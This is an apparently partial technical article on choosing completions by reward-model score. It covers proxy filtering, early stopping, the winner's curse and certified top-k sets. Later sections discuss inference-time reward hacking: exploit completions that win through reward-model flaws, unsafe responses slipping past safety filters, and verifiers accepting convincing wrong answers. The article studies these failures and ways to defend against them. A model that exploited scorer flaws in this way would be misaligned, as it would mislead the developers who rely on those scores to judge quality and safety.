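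Choosing which completions get the repeated calls also helps. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used paired comparisons to look for the best five of 30 answers. Choosing comparisons near the boundary between the top five and the rest worked better than ignoring that boundary. But when the judge's verdicts varied between calls, their rule had no clear advantage over standard rules for best-arm identification.

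*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that gives more calls to responses whose scores vary more. With 50,000 calls to GPT-4.1 nano for 1,000 responses, the largest error in any response's average helpfulness score was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 when the calls were split equally. With 100,000 calls split equally, the largest error was still 0.29. The method is meant to estimate every score well, so it also gives extra calls to completions that have highly variable scores but no chance of reaching the top k.

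Concentrating calls on some completions is risky if the statistical model of the noise is wrong. In simulations in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), adaptive methods needed 81% to 88% fewer calls than an equal split to count a judge's top-rated responses with the same accuracy. With a second model that fit the scores poorly, the intervals for that count contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs. A stopping rule that relied on those intervals would usually have accepted a wrong answer.

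### The true quality of the winner

Repeatable noise doesn't affect the certificate, since one call still gives the exact reward-model score r. It affects what the certified completion is worth. Suppose r and u are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write $\rho_{ru}$ for their correlation. Then

$$u = \rho_{ru}\, r + \sqrt{1-\rho_{ru}^2}\; z,$$

where z is standard normal and independent of r. The developer chooses the winner by looking only at the scores, which contain no information about z, so the winner's z is zero on average. This leaves

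$$E[u_{\text{winner}}] = \rho_{ru}\, E[r_{\max}].$$

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves this formula and checks it with 20,000 simulated selections for each combination of correlation and pool size. No simulated average differed from the formula by more than 0.011 standard deviations.

When reward-model scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, the best-scoring of 1,000 completions has an expected true quality of 0.8 × 3.24, or 2.59. A perfect scorer would reach the same expected quality with about 130 completions. The completion with the highest true quality typically ranks about fifth by reward-model score.

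The formula also shows what repeated calls are worth if the developer only wants a good completion. Averaging s noisy calls gives a score whose correlation with u is

$$\frac{\rho_{ru}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/s}},$$

where $\rho_{ru}$ is now the correlation for an average over unlimited calls.

| Calls per completion | Total calls | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.32 |
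| 2 | 2,000 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | – | 2.59 |

One noisy reward-model call per completion gets about 90% of what unlimited calls would. Separating the tenth completion from the eleventh took more calls than were used in the third row.

Results with real scores can differ greatly from the formula's predictions. In a program-writing test by Reddy M and Karmakar, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect scorer's gain with 4,096 candidates. Some language-model judges had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 74% of a perfect scorer's gain with 32 candidates, because they ranked the best answers well even though their scores fitted a straight line poorly. Using a rank-based correlation reduced the median prediction error for these judges to about 4%.

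### The winner's curse

The top-scoring completion in a pool usually scores high both because it is good and because the reward model happens to overrate it. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, even if the scores are right on average across the pool. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most.

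To measure the overstatement, write the raw score as true quality plus an independent error with variance V, and let λ be the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overstatement for the best of n as

$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\; E[\max],$$

where E[max] is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The share λ equals $\rho_{ru}^2$, so a correlation of 0.8 makes it 0.64. Among 1,000 completions, the winner appears to be 4.05 standard deviations of true quality above the average completion but is really only 2.59 above it. The overstatement is 1.46, compared with 0.69 for the best of 10, so it grows as the developer searches harder.

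*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the best one if it beats the current version on a set of test questions. In the first round, the measured gain exceeded the real gain by 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their noise model predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3, although it was off by several points in individual settings.

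If the noise is non-repeatable, the developer can correct the overstatement on average by calling the reward model again on the winning completion and using only the new score. This doesn't work for repeatable noise, because the model would overrate the completion by the same amount again. The developer then needs another scorer with independent errors, such as a human rater.

The winner's curse doesn't by itself make the choice worse. As *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains for randomised experiments, the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option someone picks, not on how good they think it is. Multiplying every standardised score by 0.8 to correct it leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction matters when the developer uses the score itself. For example, a developer who promises that the returned completion scores at least 2 is promising an expected true quality of only about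 1.6. The Pandora's box rule also draws too many completions if the developer treats an improvement in r as an equal improvement in u.

The ranking does get worse if the errors are larger for some completions than for others. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, even with normally distributed scores, best-of-n can get worse as n grows if incorrect completions have more variable scores than correct ones. Suppose half the completions are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10 completions, the best correct one has an expected score of 1.58 and the best incorrect one 1.16. Among 1,000, the expected scores are 2.52 and 3.04, so best-of-n usually selects an incorrect completion.

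### Scoring 100 completions instead of 1,000

The true-quality formula shows that a developer loses little by stopping early. This table uses a correlation of 0.8 between r and u, and a proxy with ρ = 0.7.

| Completions scored | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (the proxy's first choice) | 2.27 | 1.81 |
| 100 at random | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Top 10 by proxy | about 3.0 | about 2.4 |
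| Top 100 by proxy | about 3.2 | about 2.57 |
| All 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 |

Scoring the last 900 completions raises the expected true quality of the selected completion by about 0.02. This gain is small compared with the standard deviation of a single completion's true quality around the value predicted from its score, which is 0.6.

The calculation assumes that the proxy score p contains no information about true quality u beyond what is in the reward-model score r, so the correlation between p and u is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A proxy that reads the generator's hidden states might detect mistakes that the reward model misses. If that raised the correlation to 0.7, the winner from the top 100 would have an expected true quality of about 2.60, slightly higher than if the reward model scored every completion. If the proxy instead shared some of the reward model's errors and the correlation were 0.4,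 the expected true quality would be about 2.52.

The 900 saved calls may do more good on a second opinion. Suppose four different reward models each have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Arbuzov gives the variance of the average of k errors, relative to that of one, as

$$c + \frac{1-c}{k},$$

where c is the correlation between them. Averaging the four models raises the correlation with true quality to 0.86. Scoring the proxy's top 100 with all four takes 400 calls and gives an expected true quality of about 2.8, which is better than 1,000 calls to one model.

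The gain disappears if the models make the same mistakes. With c = 0.9, twelve judges reduce error only about as much as 1.1 independent ones would. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a percentage point, because the three tended to fail on the same cases. A plain average can also give bad judges too much influence. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 reward models and judges. Weighting them by accuracy selected correct answers up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average did, but they fitted those weights using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

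### When an exact top k is still worth proving

For most uses, guaranteeing the exact top k by a noisy score isn't worth the extra reward-model calls. With ρ = 0.7, a developer needs about 510 calls for a 95% chance of scoring all of the top ten. Scoring only the proxy's top 100 and keeping the best ten lowers average true quality by less than 0.08 compared with the exact top ten. Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the ranking by reward-model score. If that score has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, only about four of the ten selected completions would be among the ten best by true quality.

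The case for a certificate is stronger when k is large. Suppose the developer wants the best 100 of 1,000 completions. Scoring all of them gives a set with an average true quality of 1.40, while taking the proxy's top 100 without any reward-model calls gives 0.98. Individual errors largely cancel in a set of that size, so a model trained on it would reflect the difference. The developer can use a stopping rule to decide when they have scored enough completions, and an additive margin to avoid using up calls on near-ties at the boundary.

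A certificate also helps other people reproduce a dataset. "The 1,000 completions with the highest scores from this model" defines the same set for everyone, whereas "the best we found after 5,000 calls" depends on the proxy and the order of the calls. If the reward model's scores vary between calls, the developer can save the first score for each completion and define the top k by those scores. One call then gives an exact value, so the earlier certificates apply. The set still depends partly on random variation in the saved scores, but anyone with those scores, the proxy scores and the error limit can check it.

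The same record is useful in an audit. If a developer says a training set contains the highest-scoring 1,000 of 100,000 completions, an auditor can recheck a sample of the saved scores and test the error limit on some of the unscored completions, instead of scoring all 100,000.

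## What happens when the proxy or the reward model is systematically wrong?

A systematic error favours or penalises a particular kind of completion, so it doesn't average out over a pool. If the proxy underrates the kind that contains the best completion, a search planned to succeed 95% of the time may succeed only a third of the time, and the stopping rule won't detect this. If the reward model overrates some kind of completion, a longer search can return worse completions, and an exact top k may consist mostly of overrated ones. Filtering by the proxy reduces the harm from the reward model's errors only if the proxy doesn't share them.

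### When the proxy underrates one kind of completion

In the running example with ρ = 0.7, the best completion's proxy score averages 2.27, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so scoring the 137 completions with proxy scores above 1.09 finds the best one 95% of the time.

Now suppose the best completion solves the problem by an unusual method, and the proxy underrates such solutions by 1.5 standard deviations. Its average proxy score drops to 0.77, below the cut-off, and the probability that the developer scores it becomes

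$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.09 - 0.77}{0.71}\right) \approx \tfrac13.$$

Getting back to 95% would take about 660 calls.

An error like this barely changes the overall correlation. Suppose 2% of completions use the unusual method and are, on average, one standard deviation better than the rest. The correlation falls only from 0.70 to 0.67, which is too small to notice after scoring 100 random completions. But that 2% contains the best completion in about a quarter of pools, so 137 calls now find the best completion about 80% of the time.

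Small reward models have errors that affect one kind of completion more than others. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained a conventional 2-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on pairs of answers. It preferred the better answer in 76.4% of easy pairs but only 33.6% of hard ones, in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. Guessing would have got 50%. On the hard pairs, its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length. If a larger reward model did not share this preference, using the small one as a proxy would push short, plain, correct answers down the list, where the larger model is least likely to score them before the developer stops.

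### Why the stopping rule gives no warning

Suppose the developer has found the second-best completion, which scores about 2.9, but hasn't scored the best one because the proxy underrates it. The rule that sums the chances of the unscored completions stops after about 210 calls, when their estimated combined chance of beating 2.9 falls to 5%. By then the developer has scored completions down to a proxy score of about 0.8, which is roughly the average proxy score of an underrated best completion. The real chance that the best completion is still unscored is therefore about one half.

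If the proxy ranks good completions too low, the developer can't detect the error from the data available when selection stops. Detecting it would require the reward-model score of a low-ranked completion, which the early-stopping rule is designed to avoid computing.

### Prompts unlike the ones the developer tested

The proxy may also work worse on a new type of prompt. If a developer measures ρ = 0.7 on mathematics and plans for 137 reward-model calls, the chance of including the best completion is 73% on prompts where ρ is 0.5, and 45% where it is 0.3.

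Changing the format of a scorer's input can make its rankings less accurate. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had reward models score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in several input formats. One model's rate of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one fell from 74% to 58% when it received only the answer, in a different chat template. Hiding the question but keeping the original template lowered the rate only to 70%, so the template seems to matter. A developer who removes the prompt from the proxy's input to save compute should therefore measure ρ again.

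### Evidence from cheap verifiers

The closest evidence on unnoticed errors comes from cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question and a verifier decides which answers to replace with a stronger model's. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. They used mathematics problems with known solutions and hid the solutions from the verifier.

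With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on grade-school problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 0.12 to 0.55 as the answering model grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, levelling off from 7 billion. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to better models making more convincing mistakes. On harder problems, a stronger verifier cut the share from 0.42 to about 0.05. But it escalated 46% of the queries when only 39% of the answers were wrong, which removed much of the saving from using a cheap model.

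The researchers also retrained the cheap model on corrected versions of the answers that the verifier had rejected, which made the model worse. The true error of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the error estimated from the verifier's own verdicts stayed near 3%. Without retraining, the true error was already about 13%, so retraining widened an existing gap between true and estimated error. The researchers ran each setting once, so the path from 14% to 32% could differ in another run, but random variation in training is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

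The rates don't transfer to best-of-n selection, because the serious mistake in a cascade is a bad answer that the verifier accepts, while in an early-stopped search it is a good completion that the proxy ranks too low. The first finding applies more to the reward model. If a better generator makes more convincing mistakes, a developer who upgrades the generator should test the reward model again. The finding about internal metrics also applies to best-of-n selection, because in both designs the filter decides which cases get the check that takes more compute, and a developer can't count the filter's mistakes from its decisions alone.

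### When higher scores stop meaning better completions

The proxy can fail to predict the reward-model score r, and r can also differ from true quality u. Overoptimisation happens when harder selection on r keeps raising r while u peaks and then falls. In the standard demonstration, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. They found that selecting harder on the trained models eventually lowered the score given by the original model.

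For u to fall, completions near the very top of the ranking must be worse than those a little below. The winner's curse alone doesn't cause this fall, because the winner's true quality still rises with n when the scores are jointly normal.

Gui and colleagues use an identity that makes this precise. Let a(q) be the average true quality of completions at percentile q of the reward-model scores, with q between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-n then has an expected true quality of

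$$V_n = \int_0^1 a(q)\; n\,q^{\,n-1}\, dq.$$

The weight $nq^{n-1}$ moves towards q = 1 as n grows. With 64 completions, about half of it lies in the top 1% of scores.

For example, suppose a completion at percentile q is correct with probability q, except in the top 1%, where only 30% are correct because most of those completions score that high due to a flaw in the reward model.

| Completions per prompt | Chance that the winner is correct |
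|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 12 | 84% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 30% |

Using a proxy to save reward-model calls doesn't help in a case like this. A developer who generates 12 completions and scores all of them is right 84% of the time. Generating 1,000 and using a proxy to find the highest scorer in 137 calls takes about eleven times as many calls, and the developer is then right about 30% of the time, even with proof that the winner has the highest r.

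*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, for best-of-n and similar methods, expected true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stricter. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. To simulate a flawed reward model, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set true quality equal to the reward-model score for all but the top-scoring 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. Average true quality rose with n and then fell.

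### How often reward models fail at the top

With real reward models, this failure seems uncommon, at least in small pools. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than the average response. In one case, accuracy peaked at two responses and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. For three other models, it fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of those models has 340 billion parameters, so large models can fail this way too.

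The effect of best-of-n also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, best-of-n keeps improving as n grows when the errors are normally distributed, but levels off when they have an exponential tail. If very large errors are more common than in an exponential tail, the top scores eventually have almost no relation to quality, and the winner is no better than a random completion.

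Testing a reward model on small pools can't rule out errors in large ones. If a flaw affects only the top 0.1% of scores, it can affect which response wins in at most 3% of pools of 32, but in up to 63% of pools of 1,000. Early stopping makes large pools practical, which leads developers to use pool sizes at which nobody has checked the reward model.

### Searching less hard

One response is to pick n by measurement. HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, takes a sample of completions with both reward-model scores and true-quality scores, converts the reward-model scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which a further increase stops helping:

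$$\int_0^1 a(q)\,(1 + n \ln q)\, q^{\,n-1}\, dq = 0.$$

There is at most one turning point, so a simple root-finding routine can locate it. But the routine needs true-quality scores. The researchers suggest getting these once, from a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for daily use. The resulting n is only as good as the model or judge that provided the scores, and it may be wrong for other kinds of prompts.

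Soft best-of-n keeps the pool but favours the top-scoring completions less strongly. It returns completion i with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With λ tuned in hindsight, it raised expected true quality by about 10% over best-of-n in the experiment with the flawed top 5%, for pools of roughly 50 or more. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, tested it on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse in large pools, and softer selection limited the decline. Their analysis favours plain best-of-n when the reward model is accurate. In a test on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest improvement from softer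 selection, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

Soft selection doesn't combine well with early stopping, because it gives every completion some chance of being selected, including the unscored ones. In the running example with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7, the proxy's top 100 completions hold only a little over half of the total probability, so a developer who draws from those 100 alone selects more sharply than soft selection over all the completions would.

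Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how well any selection method could do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how readily the generator produces the responses the developer wants. Write π(y) for the probability that the generator writes response y, and π*(y) for the probability under an ideal policy. The coverage coefficient is

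$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If the ideal policy draws only from the best 1% of the generator's responses, C is 100. (A high coefficient means poor coverage.) Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over ordinary responses. For every method there is then a case in which it falls short of the ideal policy by at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

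With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is this large because an average squared error of 0.01 allows the reward model to be completely wrong about 1% of responses, and those may be the ones the developer is looking for. Sampling more completions doesn't help, because the limit comes from the reward model's errors.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical size. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the selected responses can move from what the generator usually produces, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this limit is too conservative in practice, because it restricts unusual responses whether or not the reward model scores them incorrectly.

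### Does filtering by a proxy help or harm?

A proxy filter changes which of the reward model's mistakes can affect the final choice. Call a completion an exploit if its high score comes from a flaw in the reward model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 completions are exploits that outscore everything else, and the developer scores only the 100 completions the proxy ranks highest.

| How the proxy treats exploits | Chance that each one reaches the top 100 | Chance that an exploit wins |
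|---|---|---|
| Ranks them low | 1% | 10% |
| Ranks them like any other completion | 10% | 65% |
| Overrates them too | 50% | 99.9% |

Scoring all 1,000 would make an exploit the certain winner, so in this example even a bad filter does no harm. A filter can do harm when honest completions have a chance of winning, and it does the most harm when the proxy is weak and shares the reward model's flaw. Suppose there is just one exploit, with a reward-model score of 3.0. If the developer scores everything, the exploit wins 26% of the time. If the proxy always ranks the exploit in its top 100 and has ρ = 0.7 for the other completions, most of the strong honest ones also get through, and the exploit wins 29% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the filter removes most of the strong honest completions, and the exploit wins 60% of the time.

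The two uses of a proxy therefore conflict. To save calls, p should predict r closely, including its errors, but to remove exploits it has to disagree with r exactly where r is wrong. A smaller reward model trained on the same preferences is a natural choice for saving calls but probably a poor one for catching exploits. A proxy trained on correct answers, like SWIFT, is more likely to disagree with r where r is wrong, though nobody seems to have tested whether it catches exploits.

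*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on filtering responses before maximising reward. A model generated 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. A safety filter removed responses it classified as unsafe, and the remaining response with the highest reward-model score was selected. The researchers then counted how often a separate classifier labelled the selected response unsafe.

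Choosing from 256 responses instead of generating just one raised the rate of unsafe choices from 9.1% to 13.4% with the Beaver reward model, but lowered it to 6.8% with Skywork. The responses and the filter's decisions were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the two models ranked the unsafe responses that the filter had missed. In 1.6% of cases, the filter had left no safe response to choose. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, an unsafe response outscored every safe one. (Beaver is also the weak reward model in the experiment by Aminian and colleagues.) The comparison shows that selection can make the filter's leftover mistakes more or less common, but it doesn't show how much the filter helped.

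Best-of-n can still select an unsafe response when the filter is accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the filter and the reward model both have small average errors, but the small share ε of responses that are unsafe pass the filter and get the highest rewards. The chance of selecting an unsafe response is then $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is 63% for ε = 0.1% and n = 1,000.

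Yu and colleagues show the favourable case. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to its prediction error from the reward-model score. The table compares the best accuracy at any pool size with the accuracy at 512 completions.

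| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the second signal removed most of the decline. The penalty also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the network had never been trained on, but the reward model was so misleading there that using the penalty alone worked better than combining the two. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter generator and mainly one reward model. The method also has to run part of the reward model on every completion, so it currently saves little compute. The results show that a signal with different errors can remove exploits, but a developer would still have to find one that takes little compute.

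### What a developer can do about it

For a single prompt, a random audit of 100 of the 863 completions that the proxy ranked too low to be scored would find the best one only 12% of the time. The audit is more useful across prompts. Five calls on each of 200 prompts would include about 20 completions of a kind that makes up 2% of the pool. If the proxy underrates that kind by 1.5 standard deviations and ρ = 0.7, their reward-model scores will average about 1.05 above the values predicted from the proxy, with a standard error of about 0.16. The developer can then raise the proxy scores for that kind and restore the 95%.

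This check works only for kinds of completion that someone thought to label, such as long answers, answers in another language or solutions without code. Reading the completions with the largest surprises may suggest others. Running the same check by prompt type shows where ρ is lower than the developer assumed, but it can't help with prompt types that first appear afterward. Because the audit compares p with r, it can't detect a flaw in the reward model. Detecting one requires some measure of true quality, concentrated on the highest-scoring completions. Gui and colleagues used correct answers for this to decide when to cap the pool size, and in the six bad combinations the cap raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top scores at predicting where a cap would help, so a developer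 can start with ranking accuracy.

A second proxy with different errors, if one exists, helps more than random audits. Suppose two proxies each have ρ = 0.7 and their errors are independent. Instead of scoring the top 137 from one list, the developer scores the top 68 from each. If one proxy underrates the best completion by 1.5 standard deviations and the other doesn't, the chance of scoring it is 88%, compared with a third when using only the list that underrates it. If both underrate it, the chance is 29%, so the second list doesn't help.

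Rajput and colleagues compared the two remedies in a simulated cascade that improved through retraining. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots, and rejecting an answer if any of them rejected it, lowered the final error from 25% to 14% but took four times as many verifier calls. Auditing a random 40% of the items lowered the error only to 22%, because the verifier had already judged most of the audited items correctly. These figures depend on the simulation, and real models often share blind spots.

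With two proxies, a developer can score a completion with the reward model if either proxy ranks it high, or only if both do. The first rule keeps good completions that one proxy underrates, but it also lets through every exploit that either proxy overrates. The second lets through fewer exploits but loses more good completions. A developer should therefore use the first rule if they trust the reward model and the second if they don't.
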